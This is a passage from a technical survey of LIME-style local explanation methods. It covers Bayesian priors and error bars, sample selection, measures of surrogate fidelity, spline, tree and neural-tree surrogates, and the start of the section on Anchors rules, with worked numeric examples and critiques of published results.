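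The user also has to choose the prior's strength, λ. For Grad-CAM, Zhao and colleagues calculate λ from the dimensions of the network, which gives 54.8 for Inception, and interpret it as the number of samples behind the prior. However, the formula compares λ with the data's precision, not with the number of samples. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.2, fewer than ten fully weighted samples are enough to match that λ.

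When samples were scarce, informative priors made feature rankings more consistent across 200 runs. They also made the rankings less sensitive to the kernel width. This is expected, since the prior depends on neither the random samples nor the kernel.

The accuracy tests are more informative. With Grad-CAM priors, BayLIME beat LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion tests at 100 to 400 samples. On 500 images with planted triggers, the overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger (1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one attack, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another. NeuralCleanse, which supplied the priors for this test, scored only 0.000 and 0.150 by itself. It placed the first trigger near its real position but with no overlap, so even an inaccurate prior can help if it points to roughly the right area.

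A badly wrong prior can reverse an explanation. Suppose the samples again give 0.5 with a precision of 10, but the prior mean is −0.2 with a precision of 300. The posterior mean is −0.18, with an interval from −0.29 to −0.07. The part now appears to count against the prediction, and the interval excludes zero. The interval's width depends only on the two precisions, so it doesn't widen when the prior and the samples disagree. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Showing the estimate from the samples alone next to the posterior mean would at least reveal the conflict.

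*G–LIME* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of the whole model as the prior. The method balances staying close to this global explanation against using few features, then ranks the features by a procedure related to Lasso. Li and colleagues report that its explanations are more stable and accurate than LIME's. The prior should help most when the model behaves similarly everywhere. For f(x) = x² between −3 and 3, by contrast, a line fitted to the whole range is flat, so the prior would pull the estimated slope at x = 2 towards zero, away from its true value of 4.

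*BELIEF* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2025) puts the prior on the signs of the coefficients to counter sign changes between runs. The same group had designed an earlier method, SLICE, to remove these changes. *BELIEF* was about as consistent as SLICE and took much less time.

### Error bars without prior knowledge

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, are more interested in the intervals than in the priors. Their method, BayesLIME, models the black box's output as

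f(z) = φ·z′ + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z)

Here φ is the list of coefficients, z′ is the mask and π(z) is the sample's weight. The error ε is the difference between the surrogate and the black box, and the model allows larger errors for samples with less weight. The prior on the coefficients is centred on zero, and the prior on σ² is so weak that the data determine σ² almost entirely.

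With the same samples and weights, BayesLIME's posterior means equal the coefficients from LIME's ridge regression, so BayesLIME adds error bars to LIME's explanation without changing it. BayesSHAP uses the same calculation with Kernel SHAP's weights to add error bars to SHAP values.

The model separates uncertainty about the coefficients from uncertainty about the error. The first shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, while the second approaches the misfit that remains even with the best possible coefficients. For the review "not bad", with equal weights, the coefficient of "not" is about 0.30 ± 0.08 with 100 samples and 0.30 ± 0.008 with 10,000. In both cases, the surrogate is off by 0.2 on every text.

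Slack and colleagues summarise the second kind of uncertainty by the probability density at zero error, which is higher when the surrogate fits better. A coefficient's credible interval does not include this density, so a user needs both.

### Estimating how many more samples to draw

BayesLIME can also estimate the cost of a more precise explanation. After an initial S samples, the number of additional samples needed for a 95% interval is

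G = 4s² / [π̄ × (W/1.96)²] − S

where s² is the weighted average squared error of the surrogate and π̄ is the average weight. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the centre to one end.

For "not bad", s² is 0.2² = 0.04 and the weights are all 1. After 200 samples, narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take 0.16/(0.02/1.96)² − 200, or about 1,340 more. A user who wanted a total width of 0.02 would have to enter 0.01, which raises the number of additional samples to about 5,950.

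The formula assumes that each part is kept with probability one half and that the average error stays the same as samples accumulate. Slack and colleagues tested it on handwritten images of the digit 4, starting from 200 samples. The interval widths they obtained were close to those they had requested. The estimated number of extra samples varied greatly between images, from 200 to 5,000 for the widest intervals and from 200 to 20,000 for narrower ones. A single default sample size is therefore too large for some images and too small for others. S-LIME also adjusts the number of samples, but it stops when the order of the features is clear rather than when the intervals are narrow enough.

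### Choosing which samples to query

Careful sampling makes sense when each query is expensive. BayesLIME's focused sampling draws a pool of candidate masks and calculates how uncertain the surrogate's prediction is for each. It then picks a batch at random, with more uncertain candidates more likely to be chosen, queries the black box on that batch and refits the surrogate.

On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling needed about 300 queries to come within a set distance of the explanation from 10,000 random samples, while random sampling needed at least 450. Slack and colleagues also report that explanations of similar instances were 53% more stable on average with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP than with LIME and SHAP. This improvement must come from the different choice of samples, because the Bayesian regression leaves the coefficients unchanged for any given set of samples.

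*Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) introduces UnRAvEL, which uses a Gaussian process instead of a linear surrogate. A Gaussian process can fit curves, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the points already queried. UnRAvEL chooses samples one at a time, scoring each candidate by the uncertainty at that point, with a penalty for distance from the instance. It then either measures each feature's importance by how quickly the fitted function varies along that feature, or fits a sparse linear model to the chosen samples. The first option does not show whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

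Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, criticise focused sampling because its score for a candidate leaves out the candidate's weight. It can therefore spend queries on distant samples that barely affect the fit. Their method, EAGLE, chooses the samples that should reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients most. The expected gain from a sample is

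½ log(1 + π(z) × z′ᵀVz′)

where V is the matrix of the coefficients' variances and covariances, without the factor σ². The term z′ᵀVz′ is large when a mask tests a combination of parts that earlier samples have left uncertain, and π(z) reduces the score of distant samples.

The table shows results from 500 queries per explanation. Agreement is the average Jaccard index of the top five features across runs, and the times are for COMPAS.

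| Method | Agreement, COMPAS | Agreement, census income | Agreement, digits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 14.6 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 8.2 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 102 |

EAGLE's explanations were more consistent than LIME's on all six datasets tested, although other methods did better than EAGLE on two of them. But on COMPAS, LIME could draw more than 40,000 samples in the time EAGLE needs for 500. Choosing samples carefully is therefore worthwhile only when the black box is slow or costs money to query.

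UnRAvEL's poor results contradict Saini and Prasad, who found Jaccard distances of 0.15 to 0.30 on three classification datasets, including the census data, compared with 0.52 to 0.83 for LIME. They used 100 samples and explained a support vector classifier instead of a random forest. A forest's output is flat except where it jumps, so there may be little variation for a smooth surrogate to fit in a small neighbourhood.

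Chugh and colleagues also report that EAGLE needed 22% to 38% fewer queries than BayesLIME to reduce the coefficients' joint uncertainty by the same amount. Their measure of uncertainty uses only V, which depends on the masks, the weights and the prior but not on the black box's outputs, so the same masks would get the same score however badly the surrogate fitted. The score also rose when they strengthened the prior, which adds no information about the black box. Their examples show narrower intervals for EAGLE, but they did not test how often its intervals contain the right value.

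### Testing the intervals

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals' accuracy by computing 95% intervals from 100 samples and checking how often these contained the coefficients from 10,000 samples. If the intervals are accurate, they should do so close to 95% of the time. For BayesLIME, the rate ranged from 91.4% for photographs of broccoli to 97.2% for one of the digits, with 95.5% for COMPAS and 96.9% for German credit data. BayesSHAP was less accurate, with rates from 87.9% to 98.4%.

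The prior on the error can worsen these results. For the digit 4, a strong prior belief that the surrogate fits almost perfectly reduced the figure to 72.2%. Strong prior beliefs in larger errors raised it to 100%, which means the intervals were too wide.

Uneven weights can also make the intervals too narrow, as they do in Visani and colleagues' stability index. If the surrogate's errors are about as large near the instance as far from it, a 95% interval for a long text with the package's default settings would contain the right value roughly 89% of the time.

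The test uses LIME's own coefficients from 10,000 samples as the truth. It therefore shows that BayesLIME can predict fairly well what coefficients LIME would produce with more samples, but not whether those coefficients would be a good explanation.

### Narrow intervals around misleading numbers

Slack and colleagues present the intervals as a way to judge an explanation's quality, and they offer some evidence from a test on a function of two variables that follows a different linear formula in each of four regions. The narrower the intervals were, the closer the coefficients were to the correct formula for the region. Near a border between regions, no single linear formula fits well, and the larger errors widen the intervals. So with a fixed number of samples, a wide interval is a useful warning that the explanation may be inaccurate.

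A narrow interval is much weaker evidence, because drawing more samples narrows it even if the fit doesn't improve. With equal weights and 10,000 samples, the interval for "bad" in "not bad" runs from about −0.008 to 0.008. A reader would conclude that the word has no effect, although deleting it halves the output. With the kernel that halves a sample's weight for each removed word, the interval is also narrow but lies around 0.13. Both intervals can be correct for the weights used.

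The choice of parts can mislead in the same way. If the average prediction is the same inside and outside a value range, the interval narrows around zero even when the feature affects the prediction.

Slack and colleagues also hid the parts of handwritten digits that each method ranked highest and asked 31 people to guess the digit. The error rate was 30.7% for BayesLIME and 25.7% for LIME, so the parts BayesLIME chose mattered slightly more to people, though perhaps not to the network that the explanations are supposed to describe.

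A user can test how much the settings matter by changing the kernel width, the replacement value or how the input is divided into parts, then checking whether the new intervals overlap the original ones. If they don't, the choice of settings matters more than the sampling noise, and a single interval understates the explanation's uncertainty.

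## How faithful a local surrogate is, and what non-linear surrogates add

LIME can estimate its coefficients precisely, with narrow intervals, and still produce a surrogate that matches the black box poorly. Local fidelity is how closely the two match within a stated neighbourhood. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures of fidelity

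The most common measure is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The score depends on how much the outputs vary as well as on the size of the errors. If all the outputs in a neighbourhood lie between 0.50 and 0.52, a surrogate that always predicts 0.51 is never off by more than 0.01, yet its R² is about 0.

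LIME's package computes R² on the same samples it used to fit the surrogate, which makes the score too high. With 50 coefficients and an intercept, least squares can fit 51 samples perfectly even if the outputs are random numbers. At the default sample sizes, the inflation is small for a linear surrogate. With 60 superpixels and 1,000 samples, for example, random outputs would give an R² of about 0.06. A more flexible surrogate can fit much more of the noise.

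The usual remedy in machine learning is to score a model on data it was not fitted to. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that they know of no LIME implementation that does this. Some later papers draw new neighbours and report the root mean squared error (RMSE) on them, which is in the same units as the prediction. But RMSE can be low simply because the black box's outputs barely vary. In the neighbourhood with outputs between 0.50 and 0.52, the constant surrogate has an RMSE of at most 0.01, although it gives every feature a coefficient of zero.

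Agreement at the instance, measured by the gap between f and g for the unaltered input, is the easiest to check. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME generally leaves a gap for linear models when it uses value ranges. However, a surrogate can match the black box at one point and nowhere else. Kernel SHAP's surrogate always matches at the instance because its weights force it to, so a perfect score there can't be used to judge its coefficients.

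The remaining measure is whether the explanation lists the features the model uses. This is closest to what most readers want to know, but it requires a model simple enough that someone can see which features it uses.

### The 2016 test on models with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues used this last measure to test LIME. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. They restricted both kinds of classifier to at most ten words for each review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME then listed ten words for each of the 400 test reviews in each collection. On average, its lists contained over 90% of the words that mattered, for both classifiers and both collections.

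One of the baselines removed words one by one, each time choosing the one that contributed most to the predicted class. It did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. LIME's samples remove many words together, so they can reveal a word that matters only when another is missing. The result for trees is therefore decent evidence that LIME can identify the words in a rule as well as the words in a sum.

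Even so, these models were an easy test. LIME could list ten words when the model used at most ten, and recall does not penalise wrong entries. If a tree used four words for a review, LIME could list those four plus six irrelevant ones and still have 100% recall. The test also ignored the signs and sizes of the coefficients. And a logistic regression on words is close to what LIME assumes, since it adds up one number per word and then converts the total into a probability.

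LIME can do much worse on tabular data. In the s-LIME experiments, it missed about half of the features that a logistic regression used.

The 2016 paper also includes a test that works for models that people can't interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them from a review changed the classifier's prediction. They then checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed when they removed the untrustworthy words listed in its explanation. LIME predicted the classifier's result better than the three baselines for all four types of classifier, including a random forest of 1,000 trees that used numerical codes instead of words. Unlike recall, this test covers the effect of removing several words at once, but it shows only whether the prediction changes, not by how much.

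### What a sum of separate effects leaves out

A linear surrogate gives each part of the input one effect, regardless of which other parts are present. An interaction occurs when one part changes another's effect. In "not bad", for example, the word "not" raises the black box's output by 0.7 if "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.1 if "bad" is absent. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8.

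With a term for the interaction, a formula can reproduce all four outputs exactly:

f = 0.5 − 0.1·not − 0.4·bad + 0.8·not·bad

The interaction is larger than either word's own effect, and a linear surrogate has no term for it. For any choice of coefficients, the surrogate's largest error on the four texts is at least 0.8/4 = 0.2. LIME with equal weights reaches this minimum, with an error of exactly 0.2 on every text, and more samples cannot reduce it.

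The surrogate's R² is 0.36 with equal weights, 0.59 with the narrower kernel, which halves a sample's weight for each removed word, and 0.90 when each removed word divides the weight by ten. The black box and the type of surrogate are the same in all three cases. The score rises because a narrow kernel gives little weight to the empty text, where the surrogate fitted with that kernel is most wrong. The surrogate with an R² of 0.90 predicts −0.16 for the empty text, while the true output is 0.5.

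Scores from different neighbourhoods therefore cannot show which surrogate is better. The next table scores two surrogates on both neighbourhoods.

| Surrogate for "not bad" | R² at equal weights | R² with the narrower kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted at equal weights | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Fitted with the narrower kernel | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Each surrogate fits its own neighbourhood better than the other surrogate does. The narrower kernel's surrogate is the worse of the two when all four texts are weighted equally, even though comparing 0.36 with 0.59 would make it seem more faithful.

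Interactions can also make a linear surrogate's sum too large. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 if at least one of the dog's ears is visible, and 0.1 if both are hidden. If the four combinations of visible and hidden ears are weighted equally, the surrogate gives each ear a coefficient of 0.35 and predicts 0.975 for the picture with both ears. A reader would expect hiding one ear to lower the probability by 0.35, but it stays at 0.8 because one visible ear is enough.

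### Each explanation fits one neighbourhood

Han and colleagues generalise this point to eight explanation methods. They show that each one finds the linear function that best approximates the black box around the instance, and that the methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in what the linear function has to match.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
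| LIME | masks, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | masks, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | masks that single out one part | outputs |
| C-LIME | instance plus random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | instance plus random noise | gradients |
| Vanilla gradients | the same, as the noise shrinks to zero | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | instance multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
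| Gradient × input | instance multiplied by a number close to 1 | gradients |

Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Part of the reason, on the view of Han and colleagues, is that methods describe the black box on different sets of inputs, so two methods can disagree and both be right.

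Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the chosen type can achieve over all inputs. For "not bad" and linear surrogates, d is 0.2. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that any explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. The surrogate fitted with the narrower kernel, for instance, is off by 0.36 on the empty text.

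By the definition of d, every surrogate has an error of at least d at some input, so the theorem follows from choosing a neighbourhood that includes that input. The theorem does not limit how far this input can be from the instance being explained. LIME is only meant to be accurate near the instance, so an error in a distant neighbourhood is no objection to it. The result matters more when two reasonable neighbourhoods surround the same instance, such as one made of copies with parts missing and another made of copies with every value slightly changed.

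Han and colleagues tested that situation with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 instances, they either set the features that each method ranked least important to zero or added random noise to them. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best when noise was added. A researcher can therefore decide which method wins by choosing how to alter the inputs. The same applies to deletion and insertion tests on images, which also replace parts of the input.

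Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for choosing among the methods. If the black box is a linear model, the explanation should recover its coefficients. LIME fails this requirement when the inputs are numeric and removed values are replaced with zero. For a coefficient of 2 and an input value of 3, LIME returns 6, which is the drop in output when the input is set to zero, while SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients return 2. Han and colleagues therefore recommend noise-based methods for continuous data and masks for binary data, such as the presence or absence of a word.

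The failure is partly a matter of definition, since 6 correctly measures how much this feature contributed compared with zero. Another of their examples is a clearer failure. If the model outputs the sine of a feature and the instance's value is π, the output is 0 both at that value and at the replacement value of zero. LIME's coefficient is then 0, although the output changes steeply around the instance. Masking tests only two values of each feature, so it misses any changes in the output between them.

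### Noise in place of masks

C-LIME, in the table above, comes from *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021). C-LIME simplifies LIME for numeric data by removing the ranges, the weights and the limit on the number of features. It adds normally distributed noise to the instance, queries the black box and fits an ordinary linear regression to the raw values. SmoothGrad adds the same kind of noise but averages the model's gradients at the noisy points.

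Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same explanation as the number of samples grows. If the noise has variance σ² in every feature, both coefficients for feature i approach

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the instance. The numerator, the covariance, measures how strongly the output rises and falls with the feature. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, this formula gives 3σ². The gradient at that point is exactly 0, so even here the width of the neighbourhood determines the result.

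The theorem means that a user who can only query the model can get the same explanation as one who has access to its gradients, though Agarwal and colleagues found that C-LIME needs more samples than SmoothGrad to converge. They also prove that explanations of nearby instances differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the instances. That multiple is the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, so halving σ, the width of the noise, doubles the maximum difference.

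These guarantees do not apply to default LIME, whose explanations jump when an input crosses the edge of one of its ranges. The proof also uses a formula for averages of gradients that requires a reasonably smooth model. If a lender's model approves everyone with an income above 50,000, its gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold, so SmoothGrad would give income no importance. C-LIME would still find a positive slope near the threshold because its samples fall on both sides.

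### Matching outputs and describing reasoning

Even a surrogate that matched all of a model's outputs would not show how the model computes them. One classifier might multiply the effects of "not" and "bad", and another might look up the phrase in a stored list. If both give the same outputs for the four texts made by keeping or removing each word, LIME's explanations of them are the same. A surrogate can support claims about what the model would output for a changed input, but claims about the steps inside the model need other evidence.

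The coefficients alone do not determine the outputs either. Suppose a second classifier outputs 0.6 for "not bad", 0.3 for "bad", 0.6 for "not" and 0.3 for an empty text. With equal weights, LIME gives it the same explanation as the original classifier, 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad". This is exactly right for the second classifier, but in the original, adding "bad" always changes the output by 0.4, up or down. R² is 1 for the second classifier and 0.36 for the original, which is a good reason to report it beside the coefficients.

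*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) turns this into a general argument about how much an explanation teaches someone about a model when they already know its prediction. One can picture this as listing all the models that would give the observed prediction, then crossing out those that do not fit the explanation. The paper finds that common explanations are uninformative if the model could be almost anything, but become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or that its output changes slowly as the input changes. It also conjectures that a model has useful local explanations at every input only if the model is already simple.

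A single slope shows why the assumption matters. If someone knows only that f(2) = 4 and that the slope there is 4, f(2.1) could be any number. If they also know that the slope never changes by more than 2 per unit, f(2.1) must lie between 4.39 and 4.41. The slope is informative about f(2.1) only when combined with this bound, which is a separate fact about the model. LIME uses slightly more information than a single slope, since it queries the model at thousands of points. But its user usually sees only the coefficients, and the fit on fresh samples is the closest available evidence that the model is simple enough for them to be informative.

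### Quadratic terms and splines

If a linear surrogate fits badly because the black box curves or has interactions, one remedy is a more flexible surrogate. The simplest next step is a quadratic model, which can include the square of each feature and the product of each pair. QLIME, a 2020 variant of LIME, uses one, according to the survey by Knab and colleagues. For f(x) = x² between −3 and 3, where the best line is flat, a quadratic surrogate is exact. For "not bad", the product of the two mask entries supplies the missing 0.8.

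The number of product terms grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten words have 45 pairs, and 60 superpixels have 1,770, more than the 1,000 samples the package draws for an image by default. The coefficients are also harder to read, because a word's effect is no longer a single number. In the exact formula for "not bad", "not" has a coefficient of −0.1, and a reader who overlooked the product term would conclude that "not" makes this review more negative.

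Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) build a surrogate that models curves with hinge functions such as max(0, x − 60), which is zero up to x = 60 and then rises in a straight line. A sum of hinges can bend at several places, and products of hinges represent interactions between features. The algorithm selects the features and the bending points from the data.

*BMB-LIME* (Hung and Lee, 2024) fits weighted MARS models to many random resamples of the perturbed samples and averages them, a technique called bagging, to make the result more stable. It also uses a Bayesian model to estimate the uncertainty of each feature's contribution. Hung and Lee report better fidelity and stability than the baselines, with over 89.1% consistency in contributions and selected features. Their summary adds that the adjusted R², which corrects R² for the number of terms, is "statistically significant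 by at least 80.5 percent", which could mean either the score itself or an improvement. Averaging makes the surrogate harder to inspect, since the model fitted to each resample can bend in different places.

### HF-LIME and the share of the gain that comes from sampling

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) introduce HF-LIME, which combines MARS with a better sampler taken from LEMON, an earlier variant of LIME. The sampler picks a random direction from the instance and then a random distance, drawn so that the samples all lie close to the instance and need no weights. LEMON fits a linear surrogate to these samples and HF-LIME fits splines, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the surrogate.

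The comparison used RMSE on 50,000 new samples around each instance, for five datasets, three types of black box and six kernel widths. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. But LEMON, whose surrogate is as simple as LIME's, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, which is the fair estimate of what the splines add. The table shows results at LIME's default kernel width.

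| Dataset | Forest: LIME | Forest: LEMON | Forest: HF-LIME | Network: LIME | Network: LEMON | Network: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver disease | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

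The splines cut the error for random forests by a quarter to a half. For neural networks, they clearly helped only on the wine data, and they did worse than LEMON's linear surrogates on the breast cancer data.

LIME's scores in this test are suspiciously bad. The black boxes output probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5, yet LIME's reaches 0.985. A least-squares fit with an intercept cannot do worse than a constant on the samples it was fitted to. LIME must therefore have fitted its surrogate to samples very different from the test samples, which came from the sampler that LEMON and HF-LIME use. The test shows that LIME approximates the black box poorly in that sampler's neighbourhood, but not that it does equally poorly in its own.

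Shrestha and colleagues reduce the splines to one number per feature by aggregating the coefficients of that feature's hinges. This discards the shape that the splines were meant to capture. It can also mislead, depending on how the coefficients are combined. For example, a straight line with slope 2 can be written as 2·max(0, x − t) − 2·max(0, t − x), whose coefficients add up to zero. To benefit from the better fit, a user should look at a plot of the fitted curve instead.

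### One tree for several classes

Decision trees represent interactions in a form that people can read. A tree fitted to the four versions of "not bad" would split on "not" first, because "bad" has no average effect, and then split each branch on "bad". The word "bad" raises the output from 0.4 to 0.8 when "not" is present and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 when "not" is absent. The tree matches the black box exactly on these four versions and shows that "not" reverses the effect of "bad".

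*LIMETREE* (2025) introduces LIMEtree, a method that explains several classes together with a single tree. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, and these may use different parts of the input and give explanations that are hard to reconcile. If the surrogate for "husky" predicts 0.4, it does not show whether "wolf" has the other 0.6 or whether six breeds share it. Each leaf of the LIMEtree holds a probability for every chosen class, so one split shows which classes become more or less likely when a part is removed.

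The method minimises the weighted squared error summed over those classes. If there is more than one class, it divides the sum by two, because the squared differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most 2. It keeps adding splits until the error falls to a level set by the user. The user can also measure the tree's complexity by its depth or its number of leaves, depending on what they want to read from it. The tree can supply rules, feature importances, answers to "what if" questions and counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would alter the prediction. LORE, another method that fits a local tree, also derives a rule and counterfactuals from its tree.

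The paper proves that a tree can match the black box fully under certain conditions. For images and text, a tree with a separate leaf for every mask would do so, since it only has to store the black box's output for each one. But ten parts would then need 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to read. In tables, one mask stands for many different rows, so even this tree would make errors. The method's value depends on how closely a tree with perhaps eight or sixteen leaves can match the black box.

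Trees represent interactions well but sums poorly. If ten words each add a different amount to the output, a linear surrogate needs ten coefficients, while an exact tree needs a leaf for every combination of present and absent words.

### Neural decision trees

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos try to improve on both linear and tree surrogates with a neural decision tree. They first fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples, then convert it into a small neural network. The first layer has a unit for each split, which tests whether a feature is above the split's threshold. The next layer has a unit for each leaf and uses the test results to identify which leaf a sample reaches. The output layer holds the leaf values. At this stage the network gives the same predictions as the tree.

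They replace each yes-or-no test with a smooth curve, tanh(γ(x − threshold)), where a larger γ makes the curve steeper at the threshold. The network can then be trained by gradient descent, which adjusts all the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce the weighted squared error. Ordinary tree fitting sets the splits one at a time and never revises them.

The table shows the average R² of the three surrogates on the study's eight datasets. The black box is a four-layer neural network. The last two columns show the average cosine similarity between repeated runs.

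| Dataset | R²: linear | R²: tree | R²: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California houses | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
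| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames houses | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest R² on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the Ames house prices, where the linear surrogate was clearly better. On the diabetes data, the linear surrogate was nearly as good as the neural tree. The ordinary tree did badly on both datasets, probably because the network's predictions there are close to a sum of separate effects.

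Most of the gain on the California data, from 0.297 to 0.960, came from using any tree, since the ordinary tree already reached 0.890. Across the eight datasets, the average R² was 0.51 for linear surrogates, 0.60 for ordinary trees and 0.75 for neural trees. Choosing the better of the linear surrogate and the ordinary tree for each dataset, the kind of choice Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016, would raise the average to 0.69, only slightly below the neural trees' average.

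Some of the neural tree's remaining advantage may come from overfitting. The study defines R² on perturbed samples around the instance but does not require them to differ from the samples used to train the surrogate. A flexible surrogate gains more than a linear one from being scored on its own training samples.

The better-fitting surrogates are also somewhat less stable, most of all on the digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the extra variation reflects a more expressive surrogate and may raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. But a user who runs the method once cannot tell which of the possible explanations came up. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also prove that the neural tree's slope changes continuously from one input to the next. The proof applies to a single fitted surrogate, whereas LIME fits a new one for every instance, so it does not guarantee similar explanations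 for similar instances. In the experiments, neural trees explained neighbouring instances more consistently than linear surrogates did on four datasets and less consistently on the other four.

A neural tree is also less readable than an ordinary one. With γ set to 1, as in the experiments, if a feature runs from 0 to 1 and its value is 0.1 above the threshold, the smooth test returns 0.10 where the original tree would return 1. Before training adjusts the weights, the prediction is therefore a blend of many leaves, and the path from the root to one leaf describes it only roughly.

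### Comparing the variants

These results make it hard to say which richer surrogate is best. Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and LEMON but not with BMB-LIME, which had already used the same kind of splines. They reported RMSE, while Bouyahia and Kalogeratos reported R², so their results cannot be compared directly even though both studies used data on wine and breast cancer.

Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and they think this is one reason why many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. When papers include other variants, these are often S-LIME or BayLIME, whose code is public. They also criticise papers for choosing measures that confirm the improvement they aimed for. Papers on methods designed for better fit or stability report that same property, although improving one can worsen the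 other. User studies vary just as much. In some, people work with an explanation, while in others they only say which one they prefer.

The gains in R² and RMSE do not show that people understand the black box better. A linear surrogate for ten parts has ten coefficients, while a quadratic surrogate for the same parts has 55, and a tree with 16 leaves has 15 splits. Finding out whether readers can use the extra detail requires experiments with people, like those in which participants had to predict a classifier's output.

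A richer surrogate can still help check a simple one. A user can fit a linear model and a shallow tree to the same perturbed samples, then score both on fresh samples from the same neighbourhood. If the linear model does about as well as the tree, its coefficients are the better explanation because they are easier to read. If the tree does much better, its first few splits show which parts of the input to examine together, and a few more queries can then measure their interaction directly, as with the four texts for "not bad".

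## Anchors: if-then rules sufficient for a prediction

LIME's bar chart does not show which other inputs its coefficients apply to. Suppose a classifier rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient. A reader who later sees a review containing "not good" may expect "not" to count towards a positive rating again, although there the word makes the review negative.

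Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, raised this complaint about their own method in *Anchors* (2018). They proposed replacing the coefficients with a rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". A reader can see at once that this rule does not cover a review without "bad".

The conditions in an anchor are sufficient, meaning they almost guarantee the prediction whatever the rest of the input contains. They need not be necessary, since other reviews can be classified as positive for other reasons. The method samples in much the same way as LIME, but an anchor doesn't give each part of the input a score, so Sarpong and Commey treat the method as a boundary case in their survey of feature attribution.

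### Precision and coverage

Let A be a rule, with A(z) = 1 if the perturbed sample z meets all its conditions and 0 otherwise. D is the distribution the samples come from, and D(z|A) is the same distribution restricted to samples that meet the rule. The method uses only the predicted class, so in this section f(z) stands for that class and not for its probability. The two measures of a rule are

prec(A) = E over D(z|A) of [1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0]

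cov(A) = E over D(z) of [A(z)]

Precision is the share of matching samples that keep the prediction, and coverage is the share of all samples that match. A rule is an anchor if the instance x meets it and its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Since nobody can query every possible sample, they require this only with high probability:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

They set δ to 0.05. If several rules qualify, the best is the one with the greatest coverage.

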